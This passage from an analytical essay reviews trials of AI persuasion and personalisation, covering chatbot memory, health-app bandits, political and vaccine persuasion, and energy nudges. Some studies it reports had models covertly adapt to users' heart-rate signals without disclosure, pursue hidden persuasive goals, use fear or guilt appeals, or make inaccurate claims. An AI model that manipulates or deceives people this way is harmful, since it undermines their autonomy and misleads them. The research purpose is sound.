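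More surprisingly, after five days the control and memory groups felt less comfortable than before about asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group showed no such decline for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that the conversations caused the decline.

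The trial did not test persuasion directly, since the model gave advice and did not argue for a position. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so it could easily have missed a gain of 0.16, the average in the exercise trials.

### Memory and warmth over four weeks

A longer trial gave similar results. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in the user, while the least were formal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to a model with or without access to their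 previous conversations, and to personal or political topics.

Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It did make the model seem more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and made AI seem more conscious, by 4.5 points. Warmth had much larger effects on the same two measures, of 14.5 and 11 points. Warmth also increased by 2.7 points people's reliance on the model, which included how far they acted on its advice.

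People could tell whether the model remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. But among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13 points higher for personalisation than those with a cold one. The warm models without memory resemble the smoking booklets that seemed personal but gave everyone the same advice. A persuader who wants to seem attentive may need a friendly manner more than a long record about the user.

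A user who regards a model as a friend might be easier to persuade, but Kirk and colleagues' trial measured attachment and wellbeing, not changes of opinion.

### Heart rate and pupil size

Sensors can give a model information that people never put into words. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensed but Not Told* with 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, and was instructed to infer the person's state of mind and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

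Before they knew, participants rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, participants' attitudes shifted an extra 0.57 points towards the model's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards the model in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them.

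These are large effects, but they come from a very small study that changed both the signals the model received and its instructions. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly every reply when the model had both, and in only 15 per cent when it had the instructions alone. The signals therefore affected what the model wrote, but this does not mean that it identified people's emotions correctly. With the signals, it also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might have been more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart rate. A better test would keep the instructions the same and sometimes give the model another person's heart rate.

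### How an app learns which prompt works

Some health apps learn from what people do after each message. They often use a bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines has to try several to find out which pays best, but wants to play that one most of the time.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, uses such an algorithm to decide five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, describe how it works:

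1. The app records the user's situation, including location, recent activity and how many prompts it has sent lately.
2. It predicts the advantage of sending a suggestion, meaning how much more the user would walk in the next 30 minutes with one than without. It also estimates how uncertain this prediction is.
3. It decides at random whether to send the suggestion, with a higher probability if the advantage is more likely to be real.
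4. It counts the user's steps over the next 30 minutes.
5. Each night, it updates its predictions with the day's results.

The probability in step 3 is

probability of sending = Φ((*m* − *h*) / *u*),

where *m* is the predicted advantage, *u* is its uncertainty and *h* is a threshold that allows for the cost of tiring the user with too many prompts. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose Helen has just installed the app, and *m* is 0.1, *u* is 0.2 and *h* is 0. The probability is Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. If *u* falls to 0.05 after some weeks, it becomes Φ(2), or 98 per cent. HeartSteps keeps the probability between 20 and 80 per cent, so that it never stops testing both options. This method of choosing at random according to current beliefs is called Thompson sampling.

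### Whether learned prompts work better

According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the first HeartSteps trial followed 37 adults for 42 days and randomised whether they received each suggestion. It did not use a learning algorithm. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that a suggestion raised the average step count by 24 per cent compared with no suggestion, but that the effect faded during the trial.

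A later version of HeartSteps added the learning algorithm. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports that the first eight users took an average of 125 more steps in the half-hour after each decision time than in a week without suggestions. This is weak evidence about whether learning helped, because nobody received suggestions without the algorithm. The year-long study described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* also had only one group.

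Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had really personalised its suggestions. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, its predictions were almost entirely for or almost entirely against sending suggestions. The researchers simulated the trial 500 times as if suggestions had no effect. About a fifth of the simulations produced a more extreme number of such users, so the total of 18 could be chance. However, for 17 of the 18 users, the predictions favoured sending, more than in any simulation. The algorithm had probably learned that suggestions helped many users. But an app could serve those 17 people equally well without personalisation, by sending suggestions to everyone.

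In the DIAMANTE trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) followed people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group received daily walking messages chosen by a bandit algorithm, another received random messages from the same collection, and a control group received only a weekly question about their mood. Daily steps rose by 19 per cent with the algorithm, 1.6 per cent with random messages and 3.9 per cent in the control group.

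This is the most encouraging result for adaptive tailoring, but it has several weaknesses. The analysis included 168 people rather than the planned 276. The algorithm's group started with the fewest steps and so had more room to improve. The statistical model accounted for differences in people's starting levels but not in their trends, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The algorithm also sent more messages, leaving out the motivational message 9 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for random selection. Part of the gain may come from sending more messages rather than better-chosen ones.

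A larger trial by Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, found no such benefit. It assigned 1,121 adults to 60 days of messages chosen by a learning algorithm, messages chosen at random, or only questions about their mood. Symptoms of depression fell by 25 per cent overall, and the groups did not differ significantly. The algorithm seems to have learned little, because it sent people an average of about eight messages from each category, as random selection did, and the most that anyone received from a single category was also similar. In the simple model, this suggests a ρ close to zero, so the trial is weak evidence of what a better-informed system could do.

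Learning about one person is slow because behaviour varies so much from day to day. Suppose Helen's daily step count has a standard deviation of 2,000, and one kind of message gets her to walk 300 steps more than another. If the app sends each kind on 84 days, the standard error of its estimate is 2,000 × √(2/84) ≈ 309 steps, slightly more than the 300-step difference. Halving that error would take four times as many days, or almost two years. An app can learn faster by combining data from many users, but it then learns mostly what works for people like Helen, not for Helen herself.

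A language model can find out faster what annoys Helen, because she can tell it. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared bandits and language models in a four-week study with 54 people, most of them young adults at a university. Each day, participants wrote a few words about their situation and received a message about exercise from one of five systems, chosen at random. The table shows how helpful they found the messages.

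| System | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Random prewritten message | 2.62 |
| Prewritten message chosen by a bandit | 2.76 |
| Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with a technique chosen by a bandit | 3.79 |
| Language model with the user's earlier messages and ratings | 3.89 |

The language model improved the ratings by about a point, but neither the bandit nor the history added a significant amount. Interviews suggested that people mainly wanted an answer to what they had just written. The history held only about five or six earlier messages, so this result is weak evidence about a memory that covers months. One technique, stressing the benefits of exercise, also had the highest ratings overall, and the model chose it 60 to 70 per cent of the time when it was free to choose. This probably left little to gain from learning which technique each person preferred. The ratings do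 not show whether anyone exercised more.

Personalisation might work through many messages together rather than through each one alone. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated messages a model wrote for situations they remembered from the past week. Giving the model their personality traits did not improve ratings of individual messages, but people who saw a larger share of trait-based messages gave higher ratings overall. These shares depended on when the model decided to send a message, not on random assignment, so people with high shares may have differed in other ways.

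### Persuasion over months

The results so far do not show that a few days or weeks of memory make a model much more influential. This supports premise 3 only indirectly, because the two trials of memory did not measure persuasion. DIAMANTE lasted almost six months and had an untailored comparison, but it used short prewritten texts to encourage walking. No published trial appears to have tested, over months, whether a conversational model changes people's opinions more when it remembers them than when it does not.

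In *Talk2AI* (2026), participants discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with a model once a week for four weeks. But the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four models, not to a personalised or unpersonalised version of the same model, so the study can't isolate the effect of personalisation over time.

Repetition could matter because the effect of a single conversation fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that about 14 per cent of the AI's original effect on participants' attitudes remained months after their conversations. A model that returned to the subject every week might prevent some of this decline, and a memory would let it avoid arguments that had already failed. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system built for this purpose. It records past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness,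 which strategies worked and what concessions the person made. Its developers studied it with personas, so its effect on real people is unknown.

Longer trials of health prompts are planned. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes one that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks, with a learning algorithm choosing activity suggestions for roughly half of them. The trial could show whether learned prompts keep people active after the novelty has worn off. A comparable trial of persuasion could give Helen and her neighbours the same chatbot for a year and erase its memory after every conversation for a random half of them. Every few months, researchers would measure what both groups believe about mammograms.

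## How far AI persuades without personal data

According to premise 4, the harm people fear from persuasive models depends on the gain from tailoring. The premise is wrong if models can change many people's minds without knowing anything about them beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models moved opinions by 8.5 percentage points without personal information, about twenty times the 0.43 points that personalisation added.

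### Conversation, instructions and training

Much of this effect occurs without a conversation. Some participants read a static 200-word message instead of talking to the model. GPT-4o's messages moved opinions by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models added a further 2.94 and 3.60 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41 and 52 per cent, although 2.94 is 48 per cent of 6.1.

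The table compares these gains with the other changes they tested.

| Change | Points added | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Selecting the most promising reply, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
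| Selecting the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to select replies, as in one of the personalisation tests. It had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. They found that this selection raised the effect of a small open model, one that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the project, additional training raised a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent.

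The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, two of which asked the model to pay closer attention to the user. One told it to draw out the user's views before offering arguments, and the other told it to connect the issue to the user's moral values. Both worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personalisation moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

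### Facts and false claims

Models were more persuasive when they made a larger number of checkable claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to concentrate on facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. The researchers did not vary the number of claims directly, so something else about these conversations could explain part of the relationship.

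The voter experiments in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* tested the role of facts more directly. In Canada and Poland, some models had instructions to avoid facts and reasoned argument. The table shows how far voters moved towards the candidate the model supported, on a 100-point scale.

| Candidate the model supported | Usual instructions | No facts or reasoned argument |
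|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

The models without facts still received each participant's voting intention and the issue they cared about most, with instructions to use this information. Tailoring alone therefore achieved little.

In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at two to three points, about a third of which remained after a month. They compare this with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is inexact because a one-point change on a preference scale is not the same as a one-point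 change in votes. The effect reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the model discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters had probably thought less about that proposal than about Trump or Harris.

Persuasive claims need not be true. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the models' claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate, but the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

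The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A model that produces many claims quickly may simply get more of them wrong.

But false claims do not seem to put a persuader at much of a disadvantage either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports almost no relation between the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation and whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). A chatbot arguing that mammograms are useless could give Helen 25 reasons in a few minutes, and she might not notice which were false.

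### Models against expert persuaders

The same paper compares models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. In its first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The models were instructed to persuade by providing information. The project also included a fourth experiment, on donations, and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in total.

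| Human persuaders | Points moved | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, averaged eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them, saw how well each of their conversations had worked, and could look up what the model would have written at any point. They then made about 50% more claims than before, but their improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the models' average.

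The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

This may help explain why older studies found no difference between models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which covers research up to May 2025, found an average difference of *g* = 0.02. Four of its seven studies used single messages, so the models could not benefit from writing faster. Most of those four also used GPT-3, a much weaker model.

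More claims might persuade in several ways. Each one might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A third possibility is that more claims make it likelier that a person comes across the argument that matters to them. Suppose each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being the one that would move Helen. The chance that she sees at least one such claim is

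1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent with 12 claims, and 1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 85 per cent with 37.

A clinic that tailors its letters finds the right argument for a patient by asking her a question, whereas a model that makes 37 claims may include that argument without asking. The study could not establish which of the three explanations was correct, but if it was the third, making many claims can partly replace personal data.

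In the fourth experiment, people could give Save the Children part of a real £1 bonus. Either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity asked them to donate. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and the model by 21.3 per cent. The canvassers had to work by text, without the voice and presence they would have on a doorstep.

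Much of the advantage in these experiments was temporary. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Arguing back

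People may also resist a model less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

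In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in trying to persuade it, and so did less to defend their own views. This effect requires no information about the person.

It cannot easily explain why models beat the debaters, since participants in those experiments did not know whether their partner was human. But they could guess, and they rated the slowed-down model as more human by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. It might therefore have been less persuasive partly because participants were more willing to argue with it. Long, rapid replies may also leave people less time to think of objections.

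Knowing that a model is trying to persuade them does not fully protect people. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the voter experiments knew what the model was trying to do, but their preferences still shifted.

### Whether a conversation is already tailored

Suppose Helen tells a chatbot with no memory or profile of her that she is afraid of the pain, and it addresses that fear. By Kreuter and colleagues' definition, this is tailoring. A "non-personalised" conversation can therefore still be tailored, unlike a standard letter. In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, which reports the voter experiments, one referee described the conversations as personalised and cited *Does tailoring matter?*, the meta-analysis of tailored print.

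If conversation is a form of tailoring, comparing a conversation with a static message is closer to the health trials than testing the effect of personal information. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, as before, the gains of 2.94 and 3.60 points correspond to a *d* of about 0.12 and 0.14, close to the 0.16 for tailored exercise messages.

This reading also weakens an argument for premise 2. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalisation as support for theories that people respond to messages in similar ways. But a profile could add little even if people differed a great deal, because the model could learn what it needed during the conversation.

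Alternatively, conversations may persuade more for reasons unrelated to fit. They averaged nine minutes, so the model could make many more claims than in a 200-word message. The slowed-down model could still answer objections, and its conversations had about as many turns as before, but it moved opinions 4.2 points less than the unrestricted one. Being able to respond to each person was therefore not enough to preserve the full effect.

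In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) tested whether arguments persuade more when people choose which ones to read. They gave participants answers to common objections to genetically modified food. Some participants used a chatbot to pick the objections that mattered to them, while others saw all the arguments at once. Both groups became much more favourable to genetically modified food, and the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot worked better. However, the full list already contained the answer to each person's objection, so receiving the right answer may still matter.

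Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for conversation. Besides their two kinds of single message, they tested two kinds of six-turn conversation with GPT-4. In the conversations, the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), motivational interviewing was often the least effective method, although it relies most on what the person says.

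These experiments were large enough that they should have detected a gain of three points, so the conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' results is probably real. It may come from the models, the instructions or the issues, since Argyle and colleagues tested one model on two divisive American questions. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger project is better evidence for a typical political issue, but conversation evidently does not always have an advantage.

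The Polish voter experiment in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* came closest to removing tailoring from a conversation. The researchers withheld participants' preferences from one version of the model and told it to acknowledge each message briefly, then return to general arguments without addressing the person's concerns or questions. The ordinary version raised the share of people intending to vote for Trzaskowski by 9.5 points, compared with a model arguing for his opponent. The untailored version's estimate was 1.8 points lower, with a confidence interval from 8.3 points lower to 4.7 higher. For Nawrocki, the untailored version did 0.4 points better than the ordinary one, with a similarly wide interval.

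The best estimates suggest that the model lost little persuasive power when it stopped tailoring its responses to people, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a large loss. The results for turnout were also mixed. The ordinary version made Trzaskowski's supporters 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote, and this effect disappeared without tailoring. Among Nawrocki's supporters, even the ordinary version had no significant effect.

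A cleaner test would show one person the replies a model wrote for someone else. If Helen's neighbour, who has no fear of pain, read the chatbot's side of Helen's conversation, she would get the same number of words and claims, but they wouldn't be tailored to her. Comparing her with women who had their own conversations would remove the difference in volume, but it would still mix the effect of tailoring with the effect of taking part.

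Premise 4 fails as a general claim whichever reading is right. GPT-4o's total effect would be about 9.5 points: 6.1 from a short text that cannot respond to its reader, 2.94 from conversation and 0.43 from a profile. Even if the whole gain from conversation counts as tailoring, almost two-thirds of the effect comes from the short text. Tailoring during the conversation also needs no stored profile, because Helen supplies the information when she says what worries her.

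## From changed opinions to changed behaviour, in health and elsewhere

Most experiments in which models persuaded people without using personal data measured opinions. Health researchers more often measure what people do, such as how far they walk or whether they attend screening. If behaviour is harder to change than opinion, comparing the two sets of results makes AI look more persuasive than it is. A fairer comparison needs trials in which a model tries to change what people do, in health and on other subjects.

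### From intention to action

Helen might finish a conversation with a chatbot convinced that she should have a mammogram, but never book one. Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* that the gap may widen when acting has an immediate cost and a delayed benefit. They are writing about saving energy, but a mammogram is similar because the pain is immediate and most women never learn whether the X-ray helped them.

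A hypothetical example shows how quickly an effect can shrink. Suppose a chatbot persuades 10 of every 100 women on the clinic's list that they should attend. If the effect fades as GPT-4o's effect on political opinions did, about four of the ten will still think so a month later. If half of those four manage to book, attendance rises by two percentage points.

The meta-analysis of motivational matching found a drop of this kind for self-reported behaviour, but hardly any for behaviour that researchers observed directly. The size of the drop therefore depends on the behaviour and on how researchers measure it.

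### Three chatbot trials on one vaccine

Three teams have tested chatbots on parents deciding about the HPV vaccine, which prevents about 90 per cent of the cancers that human papillomavirus causes. The trials reached different conclusions, largely because the researchers compared the chatbots with different things.

The strictest comparison comes from Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. They randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to read official public health materials, talk to one of two chatbots, or receive no message. They instructed both chatbots to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. One wrote in the model's default style, with long answers and bullet points, and the other wrote short, conversational replies. Parents had to spend at least three minutes reading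 or chatting.

The table compares each group's intention to vaccinate with that of parents who received no message. The follow-up results are from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026).

| What parents received | Immediate effect (*d*) | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health materials | 0.53 | Still higher | Still higher |
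| Default chatbot | 0.48 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | Still higher | No detectable effect |

None of the three raised the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

This trial resembles the health trials that compare a tailored message with a good generic one, because the chatbots, unlike the materials, could respond to a parent's particular worry. The default chatbot did slightly worse than the materials, by 0.05. If that comparison is about as precise as each comparison with no message, the chatbot's true advantage over the materials could be anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.12. The average gain from tailored exercise messages, 0.16, is just outside that range.

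*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper covering 930 parents, reports that the chatbots wrote 623 words per conversation on average, while the materials were between 589 and 680 words long. This helps explain the result, because in the political experiments models outdid expert persuaders largely by supplying more information in the same time. Here they supplied about as much as the materials did, and their advantage disappeared.

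Figures in the earlier version may also explain why stronger intentions did not lead to more vaccinations. Before the trial, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating at 28 out of 100 on average. The materials raised this by about 12 points compared with no message, the default chatbot by 10 and the conversational one by 7. The average parent therefore ended up at around 40 at most, and was still more likely not to vaccinate. Neither the chatbots nor the materials led more parents to click a link to book a pharmacy appointment or to donate to an immunisation charity.

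Sehgal and colleagues also found that parents' intentions were lower after conversations that addressed safety concerns more. This is weak evidence against having chatbots answer a person's own objections, because parents with stronger doubts probably raised safety more often.

In the second trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, by Xu and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo raised American parents' intention to vaccinate by 4 points for sons and 3.5 points for daughters, compared with a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents had to spend only one minute on the brochure, while they spent an average of twelve minutes with the chatbot. The extra attention and information could explain the whole difference.

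Hou and colleagues (2025) ran the third trial through schools in China and measured behaviour. One group of parents could use a GPT-4 chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks, and the other received nothing. In the chatbot group, 7.1 per cent had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent in the other group.

| Trial | Time with the chatbot | Comparison condition | Result for the chatbot |
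|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | At least 3 minutes | Official materials, at least 3 minutes | No gain in intention |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 minutes on average | Official brochure, at least 1 minute | Intention 3.5 to 4 points higher |
| Hou and colleagues | Two weeks, on demand | No intervention | Vaccinated or booked: 7.1% against 1.8% |

The chatbots look better when the comparison is weaker, just as tailored exercise messages had a larger effect against no message than against a generic one. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author of the stricter trial, says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* that comparing a chatbot with nothing isn't really a fair test. Hou and colleagues' result is good evidence that offering parents a chatbot can increase vaccination, but it does not show that the chatbot did better than a leaflet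 and two weeks of reminders would have.

The stricter trial found no effect on vaccination, but that result is also less conclusive than it looks. In the earlier version, 671 parents answered the survey after 45 days, or about 168 per group. A trial with groups of that size has only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 1.8 to 7.1 per cent. The published trial was larger, but it could still have missed a smaller increase.

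### Electricity in a Beijing dormitory

Li and colleagues tested personalised messages on behaviour that meters can record. They recruited 233 students living in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing and tracked their use of electricity and hot water for four weeks. Over the next five weeks, in the winter of 2024–25, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent each student a weekly report comparing their use with that of similar students.

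One group received the report as text and another as an image. The third received the image and suggestions from a language model, based on the student's profile, recent use, earlier suggestions and any comments. The model set each suggestion in an everyday situation and described the likely saving in familiar terms.

| Group | Electricity per room per day | Saving compared with the first four weeks |
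|---|---|---|
| Text report | 2.58 kWh | 14.1% |
| Image report | 2.53 kWh | 16.0% |
| Image report and personalised suggestions | 2.03 kWh | 32.4% |

The students with personalised suggestions used 0.56 kWh less per room each day than those with the text report and 0.49 kWh less than those with the image. Both differences were statistically significant. They also used 3.6 litres less hot water a day than the text group and 1.0 litre less than the image group, but these differences could be due to chance. For both resources together, the effect was 0.25 standard deviations compared with the text report and 0.17 compared with the image.

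The trial cannot show how much of this came from tailoring, because neither comparison group received any advice. A standard list of tips on switching off lights and taking shorter showers might have saved nearly as much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the suggestions' content, their fit to the student and the weekly updates. In a Chinese field experiment they cite, adding information about social norms raised households' electricity savings by about 6 percentage points when the feedback was about costs and benefits, and by about 14 when it was about their contribution to the environment. The model's suggestions added about 18 points compared with the text report, so a fuller message in a fixed format might have produced much of the gain.

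The results over time also give little sign that the model benefited from learning more about the students. Its cumulative advantage over the text report rose from 8.4 points after one week to 18.3 after two, then stayed between 17.9 and 19.3, although the system kept collecting information.

Missing data are another weakness. The electricity analysis covers only 169 of the 233 students, because the researchers excluded anyone with too many missing or implausible readings. Students copied the readings themselves from a university website, though the researchers found inconsistencies in fewer than 1 per cent of the records they could compare. Running the model cost about $8 per student, while the electricity and water saved were worth about $2.

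### Supplements, investments and public policy

To find out whether health differs from other topics, researchers need to test the same model on several topics in the same way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) did this with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation.

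About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided statements. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Participants could then act on their choice. For example, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply of the supplement, or put a bonus of £1 or $1 into their chosen investments. They believed these offers were real until the researchers explained the study at the end. The table gives the share who took each action, calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the cards.

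| Subject | Action | Cards | Model, told not to deceive | Model, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Gave up bonus money for the supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Health | Agreed to consult a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Finance | Invested the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9%* | 62.3%* |
| Finance | Asked to consult a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Policy | Donated bonus money | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
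| Policy | Signed a petition | 33.6% | 38.8%* | 40.3%* |

In health, the model had no significant effect on either action. In finance, it raised the share of people who invested their bonus by eight to ten percentage points. People invested in whatever mix of funds they had finally chosen, which was not necessarily the mix the model promoted. The conversation may have made them more confident in their own plan.

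The difference between health and finance is less certain than the significance asterisks make it look. For the manipulative version of the model, the odds ratio for spending or investing the bonus was 1.52 in finance and 1.16 in health. The finance figure is 1.31 times the health figure, but a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.94 to 1.82. Because the interval includes 1, the model may have affected behaviour about equally in both.

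Beliefs differed more clearly between the groups. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65 per cent switched after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 35 per cent after reading the cards. For supplements, the figures were 55 and 46 per cent. The model that had to avoid deception did worse than the cards in health. It was significantly less likely to strengthen an existing preference, and 41 per cent of those who preferred the other supplement switched, although the difference from the cards' 46 per cent could be due to chance.

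Part of the explanation is that the health cards used for comparison were unusually persuasive, which left a model less room to improve on them. They presented the information as reviews from people who had tried the supplements, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured option or had no preference, the cards strengthened the preferences of 58 per cent in health but 17 per cent in finance.

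The model also performed worse on health. Participants rated the version without manipulative instructions 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge about supplements, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy, and found it more repetitive on supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety restrictions on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. A model without those restrictions might have been more persuasive, so the weak result does not show that people are harder to influence about their health.

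On policy, telling the model to use manipulative techniques raised the share of its replies containing them from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but made little difference to its effect on people's opinions and actions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, though the model may have used such appeals more with people who resisted.

Results varied by country as well as by subject. Participants in India were more likely than those in the other two countries to commit to an action on health or policy, even though their existing views on these subjects strengthened less often. Health or political findings from British or American volunteers may therefore not apply elsewhere.

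### What the health record predicts for other subjects

Effects on behaviour outside health are often about as small as those in the health trials. The model's effect on investing, calculated with the formula used earlier, was *d* = 0.18 without manipulative instructions and 0.23 with them. The dormitory suggestions had an effect of 0.17 or 0.25, depending on the comparison. These figures are slightly larger than the 0.16 for tailored exercise messages and smaller than the 0.29 for tailored exercise messages compared with no messages.

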